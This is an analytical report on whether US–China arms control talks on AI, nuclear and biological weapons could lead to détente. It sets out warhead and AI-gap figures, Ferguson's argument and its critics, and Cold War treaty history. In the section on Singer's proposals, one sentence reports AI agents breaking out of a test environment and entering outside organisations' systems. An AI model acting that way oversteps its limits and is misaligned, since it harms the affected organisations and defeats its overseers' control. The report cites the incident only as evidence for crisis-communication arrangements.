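# US–China arms control talks on AI, nuclear and biological weapons as a route to détente

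## Background: arms control, détente and where the two powers stand

The United States and China hold two of the world's three largest nuclear arsenals and lead in artificial intelligence. No treaty between them limits their nuclear weapons or their AI. Both have joined the international treaty banning biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. Some historians, arms control specialists and former officials argue that the two governments can achieve a lasting reduction in tension only by negotiating limits on these technologies. Others put more hope in trade, or doubt that either government would accept limits worth having. Much of the argument depends on how people define a few terms that newspapers, and sometimes governments, use loosely.

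### The basic terms

*Arms control* means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way to check compliance. Peach (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges for U.S.-China Nuclear Arms Control and Risk Reduction*, notes that the limits can apply to developing, producing, testing, deploying or using a weapon, and can restrict either numbers or characteristics. The standard example is New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026. Arms control is more modest than disarmament; under New START, each side kept thousands of warheads.

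*Détente* is a sustained easing of tension between countries that remain rivals. The usual example is the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first limits on strategic nuclear forces while still competing for influence across much of the world. It ended after Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and the US Senate never ratified the next treaty, SALT II. Two countries can also have arms control without détente. New START stayed in force, though badly weakened, for almost four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

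A *confidence-building measure* is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, so their leaders could reach each other quickly. Advance notice of missile tests makes it less likely that the other side's radar operators will mistake a launch for an attack, but does not limit how many missiles a government can build.

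*Verification* is how each side checks that the other is keeping an agreement. New START provided for short-notice inspections at nuclear bases and regular exchanges of data, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit. States also rely on *national technical means*, their own satellites and other intelligence tools, which don't require anyone to enter the other's territory. These tools can detect quite subtle changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out that US officials relied on them when they judged that Russia might briefly have exceeded New START's warhead limit in 2024.

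*Strategic stability* is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build. Missile defense can undermine it. Suppose an American first strike could destroy most of China's missiles on the ground and a shield could stop the few that survived. Striking first might then look worthwhile to Washington in a crisis, and Beijing would have a reason to build more missiles now. According to Peach, Chinese participants in unofficial talks in July 2025 worried about how Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile shield, would affect strategic stability. Chinese officials also use the phrase for the whole relationship between the two countries, so a joint statement in favour of "strategic stability" may mean different things in the two capitals.

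*Economic derisking* means reducing dependence on a rival for critical goods and technology without cutting off trade. An American carmaker is derisking if it finds a second supplier of rare-earth magnets outside China but keeps buying other parts from China. *Export controls* are government limits on selling sensitive goods abroad. In this report, they are mainly American limits on advanced AI chips and Chinese limits on rare earths. Either government can pursue both policies without negotiating with the other.

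### Dialogues, confidence-building measures and agreements

A dialogue commits governments only to talk, though news reports often describe any meeting about weapons as arms control. On 19 November 2026, for instance, the presidents of the United States, China and Russia announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement laid out no steps toward limiting arsenals or managing the risks. The SI Dialogue, which Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, is also only a dialogue ("SI", for "Super Intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI). Dialogues are easy to start and stop. US and Chinese officials met on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and China then declined to continue, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

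A confidence-building measure requires officials to do something new, such as staff a hotline or give notice before each missile test. Even these steps have been hard to get. In its December 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon saw no Chinese interest in a bilateral launch-notification arrangement, according to *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* (Korda, 2026).

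An arms control agreement forbids something that a government could otherwise do. A useful test of any announcement is to ask what it immediately forbids each side from doing and how the other side would detect a violation. Both questions had precise answers for New START, but neither does for the November 2026 statement.

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. This agreement is probably best counted as a confidence-building measure. Although it concerns the use of a weapon, as arms control does, Peach classes it as nonbinding, and the two presidents set up no way to check it. Perry World House (2026), a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments find it easy to disavow an algorithm that launches weapons by itself, yet have made no formal commitment to renounce one.

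### The nuclear balance

Published warhead totals for the same country in the same year can differ by a factor of three because they include different categories of warhead. *Deployed* warheads sit on missiles or at bomber bases. The *military stockpile* adds warheads that the armed forces keep in storage for later use. The *total inventory* adds retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The figures below are for the beginning of 2026 and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a table that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date.

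| | Deployed | In storage | Military stockpile | Awaiting dismantlement | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | 0 | 620 |

The size of the US lead over China depends heavily on which warheads are counted. The United States has about eight times as many warheads as China by total inventory, six times as many by military stockpile, and about fifty times as many by deployed warheads. Politicians can therefore make the gap look larger or smaller by choosing a different measure. For most purposes the stockpile is the fairest comparison, because it includes every warhead either military could use and excludes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

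The last of these ratios is the least certain. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from its missiles. The figure of 34 rests partly on private suggestions from US officials that Chinese submarines on patrol may carry armed missiles, and the team attaches "considerable uncertainty" to it in its survey for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). The American stockpile figure is firmer because the US government declassified a count of 3,748 warheads for September 2023, and the Federation's estimate adjusts that count for retirements since then.

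China's nuclear arsenal is growing fast. China had about 290 warheads in 2019 (Zhang 2026, *China's Nuclear Buildup*), and since 2020 it has built some 320 silos for long-range missiles in three desert fields. The Pentagon put the stockpile in the "low 600s through 2024", with production slower than in earlier years, but still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Korda, who works on the Federation's estimates, finds that projection increasingly plausible. The arsenal has grown by an average of just under 50 warheads a year since 2019, and China would have to roughly double that pace to get from 620 to 1,000 by 2030.

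Whether China will manage it depends on things that outsiders cannot see well. The Pentagon believes China has probably loaded more than 100 of the new silos with missiles, but Korda's team cannot confirm this from commercial satellite images. They disagree less about the silos themselves than about how many missiles will go in them and how many warheads each missile will carry. Plutonium may be another constraint. Korda expects China to need new supplies of fissile material, the plutonium or uranium at the core of a warhead, whereas Zhang considers this a weaker limit than many analysts assume.

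Beijing says its nuclear policy has not changed. It has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, a policy known as *no first use*, and says it keeps its forces at the minimum its security requires. The United States has made no such pledge. Some American officials think China is building its new silos to reach parity with the United States. Zhang, working from Chinese-language sources, thinks the silos are meant to ensure that enough missiles would survive an American attack to strike back.

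### What the end of New START removed

New START entered into force in February 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. It allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers in total, so that neither could keep a large reserve for a sudden expansion. China was never a party. The figure of 1,770 deployed American warheads does not show that Washington broke the treaty, because Kristensen and colleagues count the weapons stored at bomber bases, which makes their totals higher than the treaty's, and include about 100 shorter-range bombs in Europe that the treaty did not cover.

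The expiry removed the legal caps, but most verification had stopped three years earlier, after President Putin suspended Russia's participation in early 2023. Russia halted its data exchanges and notifications, and the United States responded in kind. Even so, the State Department found no large-scale Russian activity above the limits in the following years. In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the limits for one more year without verification. Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but apparently gave no answer before the deadline.

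Both countries could now exceed the old caps without building new warheads. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that the United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400, one per missile, to up to 800. Submarines could realistically take another 400 to 500. Bombers would be quickest to arm, since crews could load hundreds of weapons within days or weeks. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double, though the Federation thinks this highly unlikely. The American reserve also matters to Chinese planners, because the 1,930 US warheads in storage outnumber China's entire arsenal three to one.

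US officials defended the lapse of New START by saying that the country now faces threats from several nuclear powers, RFE/RL reported. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) reported that no negotiations were under way that month.

### The AI balance

AI has no measure equivalent to the warhead count. *Frontier AI* means the most capable general models at a given time, and *compute* means the computing power used to train or run them, measured in operations or chips. Analysts mostly compare countries by their models' test scores, and estimates of the gap between the United States and China range from almost nothing to most of a year.

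The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. By that measure, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months. The data include models released as late as December 2025.

Stanford University's AI Index, published in April 2026, used a different measure and found almost no gap. Its scores come from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The best American model led the best Chinese one by more than 300 points in May 2023 but by only 39 points, or 2.7%, in March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. The Stanford report concluded that the gap "has effectively closed" (quoted in Business Today, 2026). The percentage means little because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Under the standard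 formula for ratings of this kind, the chance that a voter prefers the leading model is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the lead in points. A lead of 300 points therefore corresponds to about 85% of votes, and a lead of 39 points to about 56%.

More recent estimates concern Kimi K3.1 Pro, an *open-weight* model from the Chinese company Moonshot, meaning that anyone can download the numbers that make it work. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long such models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, an American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi at 55 on its release in October, against 58 for the leading American model. By 4 December, Kimi trailed the top closed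 models by 11 or 12 points on the firm's Intelligence Index, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). The two comparisons may use different versions of the index, so they are weak evidence that China lost ground in those six weeks.

The estimates differ partly because people quote the gap between open and closed models as if it were the gap between China and the United States. The two gaps are similar at the moment because the best open-weight model is Chinese. But comparing open and closed models leaves out any Chinese model whose weights are private, and the result would change immediately if an American company released the weights of its best system.

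The choice of tests matters just as much, because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions that are already public. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), found open models 4 to 6 months behind on benchmarks with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Results can also depend on which models are compared. By scaling01's count in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), Kimi's predecessor K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published in July 2026, but beat Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model, on only 12.

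All of these comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, warn that leading companies sometimes hold back their strongest systems, which makes the gap between closed and open models larger than measured. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, which probably makes the American lead look smaller than it is. Most estimates of that lead in time fall between three and ten months.

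### Biological weapons

Neither the United States nor China admits to having biological weapons, so there are no declared arsenals to compare. Both are parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the 1972 treaty that forbids its members to develop, produce or stockpile them. The United States joined in 1975 and China in 1984. Unlike the treaty that bans chemical weapons, the BWC has no inspection system to verify compliance and no international body with the right to visit a suspect laboratory. Members have agreed to exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories, called confidence-building measures, but nobody checks them. A government that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

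## Why some propose arms control talks as the way to détente

Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, has made one of the fullest cases for putting arms control at the centre of US–China relations. His working paper *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, dated 2 June 2026, calls for "a rapid transition to a new détente based on AI arms control".

### Ferguson's argument

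Ferguson starts from two races to build the best AI, one among a handful of American companies and the other between the United States and China. He thinks almost nobody controls either race. He lists nine things that could slow them, including shortages of electricity, advanced chips, engineers and capital, but US regulation is not among them. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, and the order President Trump signed in June only asks companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

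Ferguson compares the present with the years from 1957 to 1962. He likens the AI companies to the mafia families who fought each other in those years, and the US and Chinese governments to Washington and Moscow on the way to the Cuban missile crisis. His argument rests on the second comparison. Arms control negotiations steadied the US–Soviet arms race in the 1970s and 1980s, and he wants Washington and Beijing to reach that stage without first going through a crisis of their own, which he expects over Taiwan.

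He expects one because of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that found serious flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic estimated that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months. Ferguson likens that interval to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. President Truman did not use that monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, but Ferguson thinks Xi Jinping has little reason to expect the same restraint today and might therefore act first. The obvious move would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait and of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. Ferguson cites his colleague Eyck Freymann's argument that Beijing might be able to do this without an invasion or a blockade, by claiming the right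 to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and daring Washington to resist.

Ferguson proposes that the AI companies sign a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. The US and Chinese governments would negotiate an arms control agreement that covers AI, and would use their joint dominance of the field to stop Mythos-level models from spreading, much as the nuclear powers agreed in the 1960s to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. He thinks the United States itself needs this because it has spent more on interest payments than on defence since 2024 and can't afford an open-ended arms race. He also expects better relations between the governments to calm the companies, but this is doubtful. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that American AI executives often cite China as the reason they can't slow down,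 but the fiercest pressure on them seems to come from one another.

Ferguson's argument is weakest on timing. By his own account, Soviet leaders were not ready to discuss limits until they had caught up in strategic forces. Yet he argues that China should talk now because it is behind, which leaves it open to an American first move. A weaker country can instead refuse any limit that would freeze its inferiority, as the Soviet leaders did. The atomic analogy is also loose, because the American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, while the American lead in AI is a matter of months. The shorter lead gives Beijing less reason to panic and leaves negotiators less time.

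Nuclear and biological weapons have a smaller role in Ferguson's paper than its conclusion might suggest. He treats nuclear weapons mainly as a precedent. He notes that the world has about 12,300 warheads but only 436 working power reactors, which he takes as a warning about what governments do with a technology that has both military and civilian uses. He discusses biological weapons as something AI might help criminals or rogue regimes make, and quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, on the danger of somebody stumbling into something "10 times worse than Covid". He proposes neither warhead limits nor a plan to strengthen the BWC.

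Ferguson has little faith in the summits so far. On the eve of the May 2026 meeting in Beijing, he wrote a Free Press article headlined "Trump Wants Détente. Xi Wants Taiwan." He found it odd that détente was returning under Trump, since Ronald Reagan had risen to the presidency in large part by attacking it. By June he doubted that the meeting had reassured Xi, and he was unsure whether Trump had the skill for arms control.

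Ferguson's later writing in 2026 is even warier of the remedy. In September the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development. Ferguson (2026), in *AIpocalypse Now*, took their sudden agreement as a bad sign, although he accepted that recent evidence of what the models could do was alarming. In October he returned to arms control in a *Foreign Affairs* article with Lisa Klaassen, a doctoral candidate at Oxford, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to a Chinese translation, 虎嗅网's *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), they suggest limiting models that can carry out cyberattacks or design biological agents, and setting thresholds for release, but concede that such limits would be hard to supervise.

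### Where the idea came from

Ferguson argued for détente before he took an interest in AI arms control. In a Bloomberg column in June 2022, he hoped that détente was no longer a dirty word (Ferguson, 2022). An extract in *Niall Ferguson on US-China relations* (2022) lists three things, none concerning weapons, that he said President Biden could have done in Beijing instead of talking tough on Taiwan. Biden could have ended the trade war, persuaded China to put some pressure on Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine, and joined China in pressing Arab oil producers to pump more.

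The arms control half of the idea came from Henry Kissinger, who pursued détente with Moscow in the 1970s as US national security adviser and then secretary of state. In November 2022 he called AI the new frontier of arms control and said that without limits it would be "simply a mad race for some catastrophe" (Ignatius, *Why Artificial Intelligence is Now a Primary Concern for Henry Kissinger*). A year later he and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, set out a proposal. *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Kissinger and Allison, 2023) argued that even enemies racing to build a terrible weapon find some "islands of shared interests". Washington and Moscow both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from other countries and from terrorists. Each could suffer if the other lost control of a weapon, so they discussed how they guarded their arsenals.

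They thought the United States and China were in a similar position because only those two countries could train the most advanced models, and that this gave the two countries a brief opportunity to act. But they named three limits to the analogy with nuclear technology. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments led in nuclear technology. AI is digital, so inspectors can't count it as they count missiles. And it is developing too fast for negotiations that take decades.

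Kissinger and Allison proposed that Biden and Xi talk privately about the risks each saw in AI and what each was doing about them, with advice from a group of American and Chinese scientists. Formal negotiations among the countries with advanced AI would come later, along with an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Kissinger and Allison rejected pausing AI development, abolishing AI or creating a global regulator, because they thought great powers don't give up a technology that a rival might use to threaten their survival. They wanted to avert a catastrophe, and left open whether doing so would lead to a broader détente.

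Ferguson brought the two ideas together in *Things Not Foreseen at Paris*, a 2024 essay on Kissinger on the Hoover Institution's website. He wrote that a new détente would mean many slow negotiations, on arms control, trade, technology transfers, climate change, AI and space. Arms control was one subject among several, but by June 2026 Ferguson was calling it the basis on which détente must rest.

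### The argument as premises

The steps below reconstruct the argument in the form that would have to hold for Ferguson's conclusion to follow.

1. Advanced AI exposes each country to catastrophic harm, from the other government or from criminals and terrorists, that it cannot prevent alone. (Empirical.)
2. Neither country can gain a lead large and lasting enough to remove the danger, and trying to gain one could provoke a war. (Empirical, and largely a forecast.)
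3. Avoiding such a catastrophe matters more to each country than finishing first. (A value judgement.)
4. Neither government will hold back alone, so the two must negotiate limits that apply to both. (Empirical, about how governments behave.)
5. Each could check the other's compliance well enough to rely on it. (Empirical, and mostly technical.)
6. Both governments would accept such limits in the near future. (Empirical.)
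7. Working limits would ease the wider rivalry, including the rivalry over Taiwan. (Empirical, about cause and effect.)

If all seven claims are true, arms control is one route to détente. Showing that it is the *only* route requires another empirical claim, that nothing else, such as a trade deal, would lead to détente.

Ferguson writes mostly about the danger and the risk of war, and very little about whether either side could check the other's compliance, though the argument depends heavily on this. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each side must have enough confidence that the other is also constrained.

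In a toy example, each government values the outcome at 4 if both hold back, 3 if it races while the other holds back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If p is the probability that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Holding back is better only if p is above two-thirds, and verification helps by raising p.

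If racing alone is instead worth 5, because the winner gains a decisive advantage, then racing is worth 3p + 2, which is more than 4p whatever the value of p. Trust alone can't make restraint the better choice in that case, even though both sides would still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. They would also need a way to catch cheating early enough to take away the gain. Much of the disagreement about AI arms control is about whether the payoff from racing alone is closer to 3 or 5, which nobody has measured.

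The claim that limits would ease the wider rivalry is also weak. Ferguson argues that fear of American AI gives Xi a reason to act against Taiwan, which limits on AI would remove. But Beijing claimed Taiwan for decades before anyone built a large AI model, and it would continue to do so. An AI agreement could plausibly make a war over chips less likely while leaving the political dispute unresolved.

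Some analysts doubt that the United States and China are in the same AI race. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* describes an American government set on building general intelligence that could match people at most tasks, and Chinese leaders who are more open to sharing what they have learned. If this is right, mutual fear may be weaker than Ferguson supposes, and some cooperation may be possible without anything as ambitious as arms control.

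### Why join nuclear weapons, AI and biological weapons

Ferguson does not ask for a single negotiation on all three kinds of weapon, but the case for one rests on how AI affects nuclear and biological weapons. AI might help a small group make a dangerous virus. It might also help a government find an enemy's missile submarines or disable the systems that control its nuclear forces, and Kissinger and Allison asked whether it could erode nuclear deterrence altogether. A limit on warheads would provide less security if AI made the remaining ones easy to destroy, as would a ban on biological weapons if anyone with a laptop could get expert help in breaking it.

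Two organisations argue for talks that combine AI with one other field. Perry World House does not expect Cold War-style treaties to work among three nuclear "peers", but it thinks there may be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on others in either field. It notes that worry about AI has already led to modest progress on nuclear risk outside the traditional formats. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, published in September 2026, urged the two presidents to start work immediately on AI and biological weapons. Its subtitle says that perception, not capability, may drive the risk. A government that believes its rival is using AI to design pathogens may start a secret programme of its own, even if it is wrong.

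Negotiating over the three fields together could also allow trades between them. This resembles Kissinger's "linkage", which tied things Moscow wanted, such as American technology, to things Washington wanted, such as help in getting out of Vietnam. China could in principle offer to slow its nuclear build-up in return for American restraint in AI or missile defence. But the United States is ahead in both nuclear weapons and AI, so equal limits in either field would fix China in second place. Beijing's best bargaining chips, such as rare earths, lie outside the three fields.

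Combining the three sets of talks has considerable drawbacks. Nuclear talks deal with objects that satellites can often see, AI talks deal with software that anyone can copy, and biological talks deal with an existing ban that lacks inspectors. Each requires different experts and partners. Limits on nuclear forces would probably have to involve Russia at some point, so combined talks could bring the war in Ukraine into a discussion of AI testing.

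A package also gives each side more reasons to walk out. If each field had an independent, even chance of agreement, a package that needed all three would succeed one time in eight, while separate talks would produce at least one agreement seven times in eight. Trades between fields might improve the package's odds, as its supporters can argue. But if the three fields had been negotiated together, the dispute over arms for Taiwan that ended the nuclear talks of 2023 could also have stopped work on AI and biology.

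Several writers think the arms control model is wrong for parts of the problem. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, considers calls for an international agreement on the use of AI to make biological weapons "disconnected from reality". Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, compares AI risk to a pathogen, which can escape from any laboratory and harm everyone, rather than a missile, which one government aims at another. Countries facing such a risk gain from early warning even if they dislike each other. The analogy fits accidents and criminal misuse well but fits badly when a government deliberately uses AI against its rival, which is the case that worries Ferguson most.

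AI and biology could also be addressed together without China. The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* proposes adding AI models to the work of the Australia Group, whose member countries coordinate their export rules on ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons. China is not a member. Such rules might slow the spread of dangerous tools, but they would do nothing for détente, and China could easily see them as another set of export controls.

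### Cooperation without a grand bargain

Scott Singer, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, accepts most of what Ferguson says about danger but rejects his conclusion. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), published before the Beijing summit, calls a grand bargain leading to broad détente in AI competition "neither realistic nor desirable". It also rejects trading "chips for safety", in which Washington would relax its export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety.

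In *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain*, Singer (2026) describes an American debate stuck between people who want full treaties and people who think talks can work only if China is desperate. He objects to the treaties because the two governments don't yet agree on which AI risks are the most serious, and because neither has tools to determine with confidence whether a model is safe. Without such tools, neither government could write a precise limit or know whether the other was keeping it. The two sides' priorities already differed at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, and the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted.

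Singer would begin with narrow measures against the most extreme risks, plans for handling a crisis, and research on verification. These are worth having even if relations get worse. They also help prepare for a larger agreement, since governments that have compared their methods of testing models will find it easier to write limits later. In a recent incident that supports his case, AI agents from OpenAI broke out of a test environment and got into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an American model did the same to a Chinese company by accident, Beijing would want a quick and believable explanation from Washington, which Washington could provide without détente.

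Singer warns that a policy limited to what the two sides can agree on today could soon be obsolete. But his approach doesn't answer Ferguson's strongest argument. If the main danger is the race itself, two governments can test their models well, call each other after accidents, and still race into a war over Taiwan. The Center for American Progress (2026), a liberal think tank, tried to address this problem. It expected no treaty from that autumn's talks but wanted the two sides to start discussing how to moderate the speed of development. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, are closer to Singer. They judge that neither country is ready to slow down, but that the two still have plenty to discuss.

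A "grand bargain" can also mean something much wider than arms control. *The Case for a Grand Bargain Between America and China* (Wu, 2025) places the idea in the tradition of President Nixon's 1972 visit, when Washington gave up containing China. This view puts the relationship as a whole first. Supporters hope a bargain would help both countries avoid a war in the western Pacific, keep American companies in China's market and let Washington hand over some of its burdens abroad. An American negotiator who proposes a weapons package may find that the Chinese side has a much bigger one in mind.

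### Winning the rivalry first

Other writers think it would be a mistake to ease the rivalry before the United States has won it, or is at least far enough ahead to set the terms. *The twilight of tech unilateralism*, by a sceptic of this view, reduces it to four assumptions: competition with China matters above everything else, human-level AI is close, whoever gets there first will probably win, and control over advanced chips is America's great advantage. If all four hold, a negotiated slowdown would give up that advantage when it was most valuable. Anthropic made a similar case in a May 2026 document that Ferguson quotes, arguing that with tighter controls the United States could have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, and that policymakers should aim for a lead of 12 to 24 months.

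Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that the rivalry is political, so Washington cannot decide on China's behalf that the two will live in peace. If they are right, Ferguson has cause and effect backwards. Countries build weapons because they are rivals, and limits on those weapons would last only while the weaker side needed time to catch up.

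Talks can do harm even if they fail. The Reagan Foundation's *Slouching Toward Beijing* warns of a "China calendar", on which American officials put off arms sales to Taiwan or new export controls so as not to spoil the next summit. Three more meetings between the presidents are planned for 2026 after May, and each would give Beijing another chance to extract a delay. Supporters of arms control should take this practical objection seriously, because it applies to the long and inconclusive talks that Ferguson himself expects.

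Reagan's record gives the winners-first camp some support. He attacked détente, built up American forces, and then signed a treaty in 1987 that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Ferguson, however, argues that the détente of the 1970s gave the United States time to recover, and that Reagan eventually adopted the policy without calling it détente.

The hardest problem for this camp is that China trails the United States by only months. Brundage, in *New Article with Grace Werner*, argues that China will inevitably have powerful AI, so the United States has a strong interest in how safely China develops it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent advocate of chip controls, called in September 2026 for slower AI development and for coordination with authoritarian governments where possible.

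Advocates of winning expect a bigger US lead to make Beijing more careful, while Ferguson expects it to make Beijing more likely to strike. His evidence is thin. He infers Xi's state of mind partly from an article in which China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for research into the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets. A worried government might call for these measures, but so might one with no plan to attack anyone.

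## What US–Soviet arms control shows about when talks work

Ferguson credits negotiated limits with steadying the US–Soviet rivalry. If he is right, relations should have improved after the treaties. Sometimes they did, but sometimes relations improved first, and some of the limits stayed in place after relations worsened again.

### The order of events

In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two governments came closer to nuclear war than at any other time. They set up the hotline the following June, and in August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. Kimball and Boese's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* calls it the first agreement to regulate the nuclear competition. No lasting détente followed. The United States sent troops to Vietnam, and the Soviet Union began a huge build-up of long-range missiles. The two governments still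 worked together on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which aimed to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in 1969. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited missile defences, and an Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Détente was then at its height. It weakened as the rivals backed opposite sides in wars in Africa and Asia, and détente had many opponents in Washington by the time President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan six months later, Carter gave up on ratification and led a boycott of the 1980 Moscow Olympics.

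Talks on intermediate-range missiles opened in October 1981. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Western Europe, and the two sides did not agree to resume until January 1985, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. At Reykjavik in October 1986, President Reagan and the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed abolishing nuclear weapons but disagreed over Reagan's plan for a missile shield. The summit looked like a failure, according to a commentary in Stars and Stripes, but the two leaders signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty fourteen months later.

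| Treaty | Signed | Main limit | How each side checked | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban | 1963 | No nuclear tests except underground | National technical means | Still in force |
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | National technical means | US left in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Five-year freeze on launchers for long-range missiles | National technical means | Expired in 1977 |
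| SALT II | 1979 | 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers each | National technical means | Never ratified; US dropped its limits in 1986 |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection as well | US left in 2019, after accusing Russia of cheating |

### Did treaties ease relations, or the reverse?

Susan Thornton, a retired American diplomat who ran East Asia policy at the State Department until 2018, thinks better relations should come before arms control. Writing for the Stimson Center, she points out that Washington and Moscow made their agreements during a period of détente, which is one reason she doubts that American officials can reach similar ones with China. Greiner makes much the same argument about the 1987 treaty in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*. He thinks the missiles would have stayed in Europe if Reagan and Gorbachev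 had not come to trust each other.

In the failed talks of 1981–83, Reagan proposed that both sides give up their intermediate-range missiles entirely, and Moscow refused. It also rejected a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe, which the two chief negotiators had worked out informally in July 1982. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted roughly what Reagan had first proposed, so the change must have been in what Gorbachev thought his country could afford, or in what he thought of Reagan. He had also freed the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov from internal exile and loosened censorship, which impressed some Americans who doubted that the Soviets would keep their agreements.

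The historian Stephan Kieninger gives much more credit to the negotiations. George Shultz, who became Reagan's secretary of state in 1982, expected that solving small problems would make the big ones easier. In the spring of 1983, a month after Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", Shultz suggested renewing a cultural agreement and opening consulates in Kiev and New York. Reagan also let him pursue a long-term grain deal. Kieninger describes the arms control diplomacy that followed as a continuous effort to build confidence. The INF Treaty then opened the way to talks on short-range nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and conventional forces in Europe. This is probably the best historical support for Ferguson, but it supports a milder claim than his, because Shultz's first steps had nothing to do with weapons and the treaty came more than four years later.

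Historians also disagree about how much SALT I, signed in 1972, contributed to détente. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* describes it as a milestone that helped both governments play down ideology and look for common security interests. But the two governments had already made progress on Germany, their most dangerous quarrel. Moscow signed a treaty on Germany's postwar borders in 1970, and the four powers occupying Berlin reached an agreement on the city in 1971.

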